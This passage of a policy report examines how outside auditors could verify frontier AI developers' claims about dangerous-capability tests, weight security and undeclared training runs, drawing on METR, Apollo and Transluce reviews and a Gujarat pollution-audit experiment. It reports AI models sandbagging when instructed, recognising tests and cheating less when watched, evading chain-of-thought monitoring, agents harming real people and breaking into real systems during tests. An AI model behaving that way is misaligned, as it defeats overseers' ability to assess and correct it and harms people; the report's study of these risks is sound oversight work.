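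A dishonest company could give the auditor a weaker model than the one it sells, or train the model to do badly on biology. A hidden instruction to underperform might be enough. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises research by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that some models can underperform strategically when told to. The institute had no evidence at that point of models doing so unprompted.

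White-box access makes these tricks harder. Fine-tuning the model on a few biology problems would probably restore a suppressed ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors catch substitutions by building a statistical signature of the model they tested and checking it against the one customers are using. To cheat, a company would then have to keep the dangerous model away from customers altogether. That is possible, and it would leave the auditor with the same problem as an undeclared training run.

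### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest company's test results are becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. In November 2026, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* cited figures from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour, and in 43 per cent of the transcripts it found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

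peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers a rough idea of the size of the effect in one case. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming-style task in 34 per cent of attempts. After peralice added a single line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an auditor who had tested only with the extra line would have reported a far more honest model than customers were getting. American models are not a special case, either. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

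These figures probably overstate the effect on the test claim. A test of biological knowledge measures what a model can do, and a model that recognizes the test may still perform as well as it can. Test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its users.

Auditors have been able to fall back on reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it is probably being tested, the auditor can discount the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on this method, recommended it but warned that it might not last. In December 2026 AISI reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.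 According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models can now solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning contains when asked.

This strengthens the case for white-box access, since an auditor who can't trust the model's answers or written reasoning needs other evidence. Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor judged that auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately built into a model, if the model is aware of the goal, for instance by using white-box techniques. Taylor also thought that today's models may be easier to audit than later ones.

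### The weights claim

A company may claim that it keeps its model's weights under a stated list of security controls. Black-box access doesn't help an auditor check this, and white-box access helps little, because it lets the auditor study the weights but not find out where other copies are. Nearly all the evidence comes from access logs, permission settings, staff interviews and attempts to break in.

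Suppose the list requires two approvals for every copy. The auditor could draw 50 copies at random from the log and check each for both approvals. If 5 per cent of all copies lacked an approval, the auditor would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1 per cent lacked one, the auditor would find nothing wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a company is careless, but a poor way to find a rare and very serious breach, such as a spy obtaining a single copy.

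A dishonest company could also make copies on a system that doesn't keep a log, or leave a machine off its list of places where the weights are stored. The auditor can make such deception riskier by planting a dummy file and having a hired hacker try to steal it, or by asking engineers separately how they move models. Even if the auditor confirms the company's claim that its controls are in place, a good thief might still have got past them and stolen the weights.

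### The training-run claim

The company says it has done no unreported training run above 10^26 operations since the start of the year. An auditor can check the size of a *declared* run fairly well. As a rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment of training text, so a conventional model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion fragments. The auditor can get the number of weights through white-box access and the amount of text from the training records.

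An auditor can't query or inspect models from undeclared training runs, so checking a claim about such runs has to start with the computers. Brundage and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for systematically tracking how a company uses its computing power, so that a large undisclosed run would show up as computing power the company hasn't accounted for.

A developer could hide a training run in a fairly small share of its computing. A company with 100,000 AI chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days using all of them, or in 290 days using a tenth. If it put that tenth to work on a secret model on 1 January, it would finish in October. An auditor who had traced 90 per cent of the year's computing to legitimate jobs could have missed the run entirely.

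The company could hide such a run in two ways, which call for different evidence. It could use chips that the auditor doesn't know about, perhaps rented through a subsidiary or in another country. The best records for detecting this are ones the company didn't write, such as chip makers' invoices, cloud providers' bills and electricity meter readings (10,000 chips of this kind would draw more than ten megawatts). Or it could use chips the auditor does know about and label the job as something else, such as answering customers' questions. Invoices and meter readings would then look normal, so the auditor would need detailed logs of what the chips were doing and some assurance that nobody had edited them.

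Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of logs, cryptographic proof of how a company trained each model, and rewards for employees who report unaccounted-for computing. They also concede that effective compute accounting is technically difficult, and that in less demanding audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's word for how much compute it used. This is a problem for a government that wants to pass the training-run claim on to a rival.

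### When the auditor examines the wrong thing

An auditor can be right about everything in the audit and still leave readers with a false belief about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which somebody treats part of the company as the whole.

The most obvious gap in access arises when an auditor sees only the flagship model. A frontier developer has many models at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The test claim covers the "newest model", which most readers would take to mean the most capable one. But the company might have a stronger model that its researchers have been using for months and that it considers unfinished. An auditor could confirm the claim without learning that this model exists.

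Auditors can also err by inferring the safety of a whole system from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out in pieces when other software breaks the job into steps and gives the model tools. Conversely, tight controls may make a worrying model fairly safe. In a security audit, an auditor makes the same error by finding the service that customers log in to well defended and not inspecting the research servers where the weights are. Brundage and colleagues also count testing one configuration of a system when customers are using another as this kind of mistake.

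Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. This is sound, but it makes the audit far more expensive and intrusive. A government that needs only three claims checked might prefer to word those claims better. If the declaration covered "every model that more than ten employees can use" instead of "our newest model", the auditor would have to look for the internal one.

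### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers need a way to tell a quick audit from a deep one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with filters off; some documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
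| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; samples of logs; computing records; interviews | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; any record, system or person | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

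At AAL-1, a small team tests one system and largely accepts what the company tells it about everything else. This audit could support a modest version of the test claim, for example that three weeks of testing found no sign of the dangerous ability. It would miss abilities that take skill to bring out and anything the company deliberately concealed.

An AAL-2 audit relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers. The auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, confirms that the audited model is the one on sale, and interviews staff to see whether they follow the written rules. This should catch carelessness and selective reporting, so it would suit the test claim and much of the weights claim. Although the auditor sees records of how the company allocates its computing, Brundage and colleagues do not expect an AAL-2 audit to detect undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud.

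At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years, can look into anything, and watches training runs as they happen. The funding must come from outside the company. One sample conclusion for this level is that compute accounting confirms there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold, which nearly repeats the training-run claim. That conclusion still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. A reader who thought the company would cheat whenever it could would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

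Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-4 with agreements between the United States and China in mind. Several independent teams would assume that a rich and determined company was trying to deceive them. They would use hardware that certifies what it has computed, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and make unannounced visits. Governments would probably have to take part, and auditors might need security clearances.

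They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult at present, and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in the table were based on large investments starting soon. The price of the audits themselves shouldn't be the obstacle, since even $5 million a year is only 0.05% of the $10 billion that a company must have spent to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Auditors still lack reliable compute accounting, tamper-proof logging and companies willing to be watched this closely.

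A weakness of the scale is that it ranks audits by their length, access and methods rather than by how many false declarations they would miss. Someone could estimate the number missed by having a cooperative company hide a few violations and seeing how many an AAL-2 team found.

### What developers have to lose

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safety filters. Even with partial access, researchers have worked out details of a closed model's size and architecture from only the probabilities it assigned to words. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to the next. The helpful-only version that an auditor needs for the test claim would also be useful to criminals.

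Outside testers also have accidents. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access for a test of their hacking ability, and some of them took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. A private firm with thirty staff could make the same mistake as this well-funded government institute.

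Casper and colleagues reply that developers already accept a similar risk from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This argument is fair for trade secrets but less convincing for weights, because most employees can do their jobs without access to them.

Several arrangements would let an auditor see more while taking away less:

- **On-site review.** The auditor works at the company's offices, on the company's machines. Nuclear inspectors have long worked inside the plants they check. AI companies have tried it too: Goyal and colleagues mention three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices in 2026 investigating an incident, under tight limits on what they could ask and publish.
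- **Restricted teams.** A few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material and report only their conclusions to the others. Companies do this in mergers, where the two sides may still be competitors if the deal falls through. In AI auditing it is mostly still a proposal.
- **Secure remote analysis.** The auditor sends a program to run on the real model and receives only the results. One version uses a sealed area of a chip, so that the auditor can't copy the weights and the company can't read the test questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at full scale.
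- **Automated summaries.** An AI system reads material that is too sensitive to share, such as internal messages, and gives the auditor a summary. This too is mostly a proposal. The auditor would have to trust the system, which is a problem if the company under audit made it. Planting a few incriminating messages and checking whether they turned up in the summary would be a sensible precaution.

Secure remote analysis looks the most promising for the test claim, because the auditor needs to run tests on the model but doesn't need a copy of it. It would help little with the weights claim, which depends on seeing how people and machines behave at the company, so on-site work is hard to avoid. The training-run claim would need both, because a program could add up the computing logs without revealing the company's research plans, but a person would still have to count the chips on site.

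Companies will sometimes refuse access, for good or bad reasons, and an auditor may struggle to tell which. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, the auditor counts the gap against the company and says so in the report.

### How long a finding lasts

A company can make an old test result misleading without retraining the model, for example by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users to a different version. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can't help much with a biological weapon, and a month later the company connects it to software for designing proteins. The model may now be more dangerous, even if its score on the old test hasn't changed.

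Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check more often the things that change faster. The way a company makes safety decisions changes slowly, so auditors would review it thoroughly once or twice a year. A new training run or release would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would cover settings that can change within hours. Each finding would carry conditions, including the model version, safety settings and form of release. A material change in one of these could lower the finding's level instead of voiding the finding.

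Under this plan, the auditor needs to recheck the test claim with a new test after every material change. For the weights claim, the auditor would want automatic alerts when somebody gains access to the file or switches off a control. A finding on the training-run claim does not need updating, but the government would need a new finding for each later period.

Nobody has settled what counts as a material change. If every update counted, a company that updated its model weekly would need about 50 new tests a year. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testers are already short of time and computing power. If only major releases counted, a company could make an equally large change through a series of minor ones. A workable rule might require a short automated test after every update, and a full audit whenever the score moved by more than an agreed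 amount or the company gave the model a new kind of tool. The auditor would have to keep the short test's questions secret and change them often, because the company's models would take the test so frequently.

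## What have outside reviewers found at the leading AI companies?

The closest trials of private auditing so far are voluntary reviews, many of them by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. METR began in October 2025 by reviewing Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts and other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long exercise on the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. This suggests that competing companies will accept the same outside reviewer if they find the terms acceptable.

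### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had as of 15 July, including an unreleased one it called Model 2. It said there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In February it had rated the risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

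Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument into eight claims. The first is that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic then argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is hardly an independent check.

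Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review probably falls short of even the lowest AI Assurance Level, which includes some testing. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but none to its conclusions.

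The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion that a risk is low while rejecting much of the argument for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model capable of causing one, misalignment in that model, and safeguards that fail to stop it. The company and the reviewer both put the chance of the first at 1 per cent. The company puts the other two at 2 per cent and 20 per cent, for a total risk of 0.004 per cent. The reviewer finds the company's evidence weak and puts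 them at 20 per cent and 50 per cent, for a total of 0.1 per cent. Both might call the risk low, even though the reviewer's estimate is 25 times the company's.

Now suppose the next model is much more capable, and both raise the first number to 50 per cent. The company's estimate rises to 0.2 per cent, and the reviewer's to 5 per cent. They disagreed all along, but the old model was so weak that both estimates were low. If a government had told another state only that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low, that state would not have known that the company and the reviewer might disagree about the next model's risk.

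METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had undermined Anthropic's alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

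Those weeks of public use are good evidence, but they weren't part of the company's argument. A government won't have such evidence if it wants assurance about a model before its release, or about one the company uses only internally.

In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. This time METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For both the March and May reviews, METR published one document on the text it originally received and another on Anthropic's revised text. Other auditors should do the same, because otherwise a company could fix its weakest arguments just before publication without readers learning how weak they had been.

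### What the public version left out

Anthropic's internal risk report contained examples that the company withheld from the public version. In the October review, these examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of how a monitor failed could help somebody make it fail again. But the omissions made the company look better than it was. METR's sentence about them is still useful, because readers can tell from it which way to adjust their view. An auditor should at least be free to say whether omissions make a company look better or worse.

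On 5 November METR published two reviews based on much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

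Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review, which was based on one document. For its November review, METR saw extensive internal data but could publish only a minority of the most important evidence. This will probably be common, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is progressing is also what its competitors most want. Public readers then have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

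The other review compared Anthropic's risk report with the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly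 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

If Anthropic had declared this to its government, an auditor could have confirmed that the figure, 1.97, was below 2. The statement would still have been misleading, because nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2 per cent. The test claim in the invented declaration could mislead in the same way if the model scored just below the threshold. A government would do better to ask for the score and its margin of error, and decide for itself whether the score is too close to the threshold.

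### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking the finished model shortly before release is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before then. Apollo also argues that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

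Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. They have company equipment, workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited publication rights.

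OpenAI divided the work among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table leaves out Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity and mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers.

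| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Extra limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models | Close to that of the company's own risk team | None beyond narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
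| METR at OpenAI (first of two planned assessments) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and model versions from that run | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score.)

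Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff start in early December and can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves which staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. METR can also be selective about funding, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

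The terms give Transluce some protection. It will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. If it takes its job seriously, someone with authority over the company will read about every problem Transluce found.

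Even so, Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than his promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the pledge. That conclusion seems right for now, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to broaden and deepen the access in early 2027.

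The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for a government that wants to vouch for OpenAI. A foreign government is likely to care most about the models a company has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce found something alarming in it, the board committee would learn of it, but the public report could not mention it.

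Anthropic's arrangement is better for finding unexpected problems, because six people who can look around freely may come across something that nobody thought to put in a contract. OpenAI's relies less on one organisation's judgment, because several teams with different skills look at the company. The two approaches would work well together, and METR now works with both companies.

Outside scrutiny has already changed some practices. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

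### Whether staff will speak freely

Auditors learn a lot from talking to staff. An engineer may mention that a team skips a security check whenever a deadline is close, which wouldn't appear in any policy document. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from discussions with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

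The rule makes sense because employees can be wrong about things outside their own work. But Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard to get the confirmation, and in a small team it may be obvious who said it. Employees at OpenAI have particular reason to worry about this.

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

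The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and many OpenAI employees probably can't either. That uncertainty is bad for an audit. Employees who believe OpenAI's account will think the rules on sensitive information are easy to break, and will check with a manager before telling an evaluator anything interesting. Employees who believe the researchers' account will say as little as possible. In both cases the evaluator hears less and won't know what is missing.

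OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator without asking permission. A government that licensed auditors could go further and make it illegal to punish an employee for answering an auditor's questions truthfully. The auditor could then keep the employee's name out of the file the company sees.

### What a government could have certified

A government could honestly have reported, based on METR's October review, that three experienced evaluators read Anthropic's internal risk report and thought the risk from its July models was probably low. But their conclusion is an expert opinion about a risk, and it cannot be true or false in the way that a declaration about a training run can.

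Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that most of what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise for anybody to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. METR's November experience suggests that companies will resist publishing the best evidence. A government could still get many of the benefits by reading the unredacted reports and employing scientists who can challenge them.

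The invented declaration is more precise, so the reviews can be compared with it. They come closest to supporting its claim about testing, because the embedded evaluators can see the company's own test results and, at OpenAI, versions of a model from different stages of training. But the OpenAI teams are studying whether models misbehave, not how much they know about biological weapons, so a government would have to ask specifically for that test.

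To check the claim about weights, a reviewer would have had to test the security controls. Anthropic's risk report briefly describes how the company protects its weights, but in October METR could only read that description, which is a poor way to check a control. The Next Web found in the same report that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over the eleven months to April 2026. An auditor who visited in December 2025 and confirmed that the company's public models had filters would have been right, but would have missed the unfiltered contractor chats.

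The training-run claim is the least well verified. None of the arrangements is designed to account for all of a company's computing. METR's work at OpenAI covers the largest reinforcement learning run, but METR has to rely on OpenAI to identify that run.

Even a company trying to be complete can leave things out. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

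Anthropic found the mistake just by preparing for METR's review, which supports the case for outside review. The mistake is also a reason for caution about the training-run claim. If Anthropic had declared in early August that there had been only three incidents, it would have been sincere but wrong, and an auditor who checked the 141,000 transcripts would have agreed with it.

All of these reviews took place because a company consented. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In the sharply critical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is too harsh about METR's usefulness, since METR has often criticised Anthropic in public and Anthropic let the October review appear when it could have vetoed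 it. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. If the US government had vouched for Anthropic on the strength of METR's work, and Anthropic had then ended the arrangement, the government would have had to tell the other state that it no longer knew whether its assurance was true.

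## Can an auditor be independent of the developer that pays it?

Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, so it risks only its access if OpenAI dislikes the findings. A commercial auditor would also risk its fee. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer selects the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one next time. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and other developers will notice which firms are.

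This pressure is worse when the auditor has few clients. Suppose an audit firm's clients all pay equal fees, and one will leave if the firm refuses to sign a false declaration. If the firm signs and somebody finds out, it loses its licence and all its clients. With 100 clients, a refusal costs the firm 1 per cent of its income, so a firm that cared only about money would refuse if the chance of exposure was above 1 per cent. With five clients, it would refuse only if that chance was above 20 per cent. Most auditors care about more than money, but an AI auditor might well have only five clients.

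Other ties can influence an auditor even if the audit fee does not. A firm that helped design a developer's security controls would be reviewing its own work if it later audited them, and it would also have consulting income to protect. Developers pay their staff very well, so a junior auditor may hope to work for the developer being audited.

People also move from developers to auditing. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, which METR now reviews. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was OpenAI's policy chief and now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits. The nonprofit has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage calls the donors "people who know where the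 bodies are buried" and thinks they want more accountability. He may well be right, but many of them probably own shares that would lose value after a bad audit.

Investors and donors overlap as well. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is also a major donor to AI safety nonprofits. In a field this small, an auditor who writes a harsh report may upset former colleagues, friends and donors, although none of these ties shows that anybody has softened a report.

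### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent the regulator a report.

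The system had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

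The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
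- **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the same engineers took readings at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56 per cent were. The false reports clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. A plant that passed narrowly presumably attracted less attention than one that passed easily.

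Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully on plants that it had not chosen and that did not pay it. So the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Auditors still reported too many soot and dust readings just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

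These results show roughly how often an auditor signs a false statement, which is what a foreign government would want to know. Auditors passed at least 65 per cent of the readings that were really over the limit under the old system, and at least about 14 per cent under the new one. If a government were 70 per cent sure of a declaration, as in the earlier example, a signature would raise its confidence to 77 per cent using the old system's figure and to 94 per cent using the new one's.

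In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network that runs such trials. The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

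Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power if it exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so when it was only slightly over. Better audits seem to have changed behaviour where a penalty was likely.

Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. The new rules also require a second check of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

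### How much of this applies to AI

Many of the safeguards that failed in Gujarat are now proposed for AI. The old system had certified auditors, a limit on how long they could stay with a client and the threat of losing their certificates. None of this prevented widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid the auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor paid a generous flat fee could keep it and still take a bribe. A government that adopted only random assignment for AI auditors could not expect the full result.

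Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could return ten days later and measure the same chimney. A second team could likewise repeat the biological-weapons test in the invented declaration if the developer kept an exact copy of the model, and could check the claim about model weights by inspecting a fresh sample of access logs. The training-run claim is harder to recheck, because a second team would have to search for hidden computing and might miss it for the same reasons as the first.

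Rechecking only a sample of audits works less well when there are few developers. Rechecking a fifth of the readings from more than 200 plants gives a good idea of which auditors are lying, but with six AI companies, rechecking a fifth of the audits means about one a year, and an auditor might go several years without a check. A government should instead recheck part of every audit, which is feasible with so few.

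Yearly reassignment would also waste a lot of effort. A pollution auditor needs about a day per visit, but an auditor at a frontier developer may need months to learn how the company trains and stores its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have this much to learn. Three or four years seems reasonable for AI, if the developer cannot end the assignment early.

Having only a few *auditors* could help in one way, because a well-known firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but add that reporting in the United States has not stayed reliable without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

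### Factory audits, credit ratings and Enron

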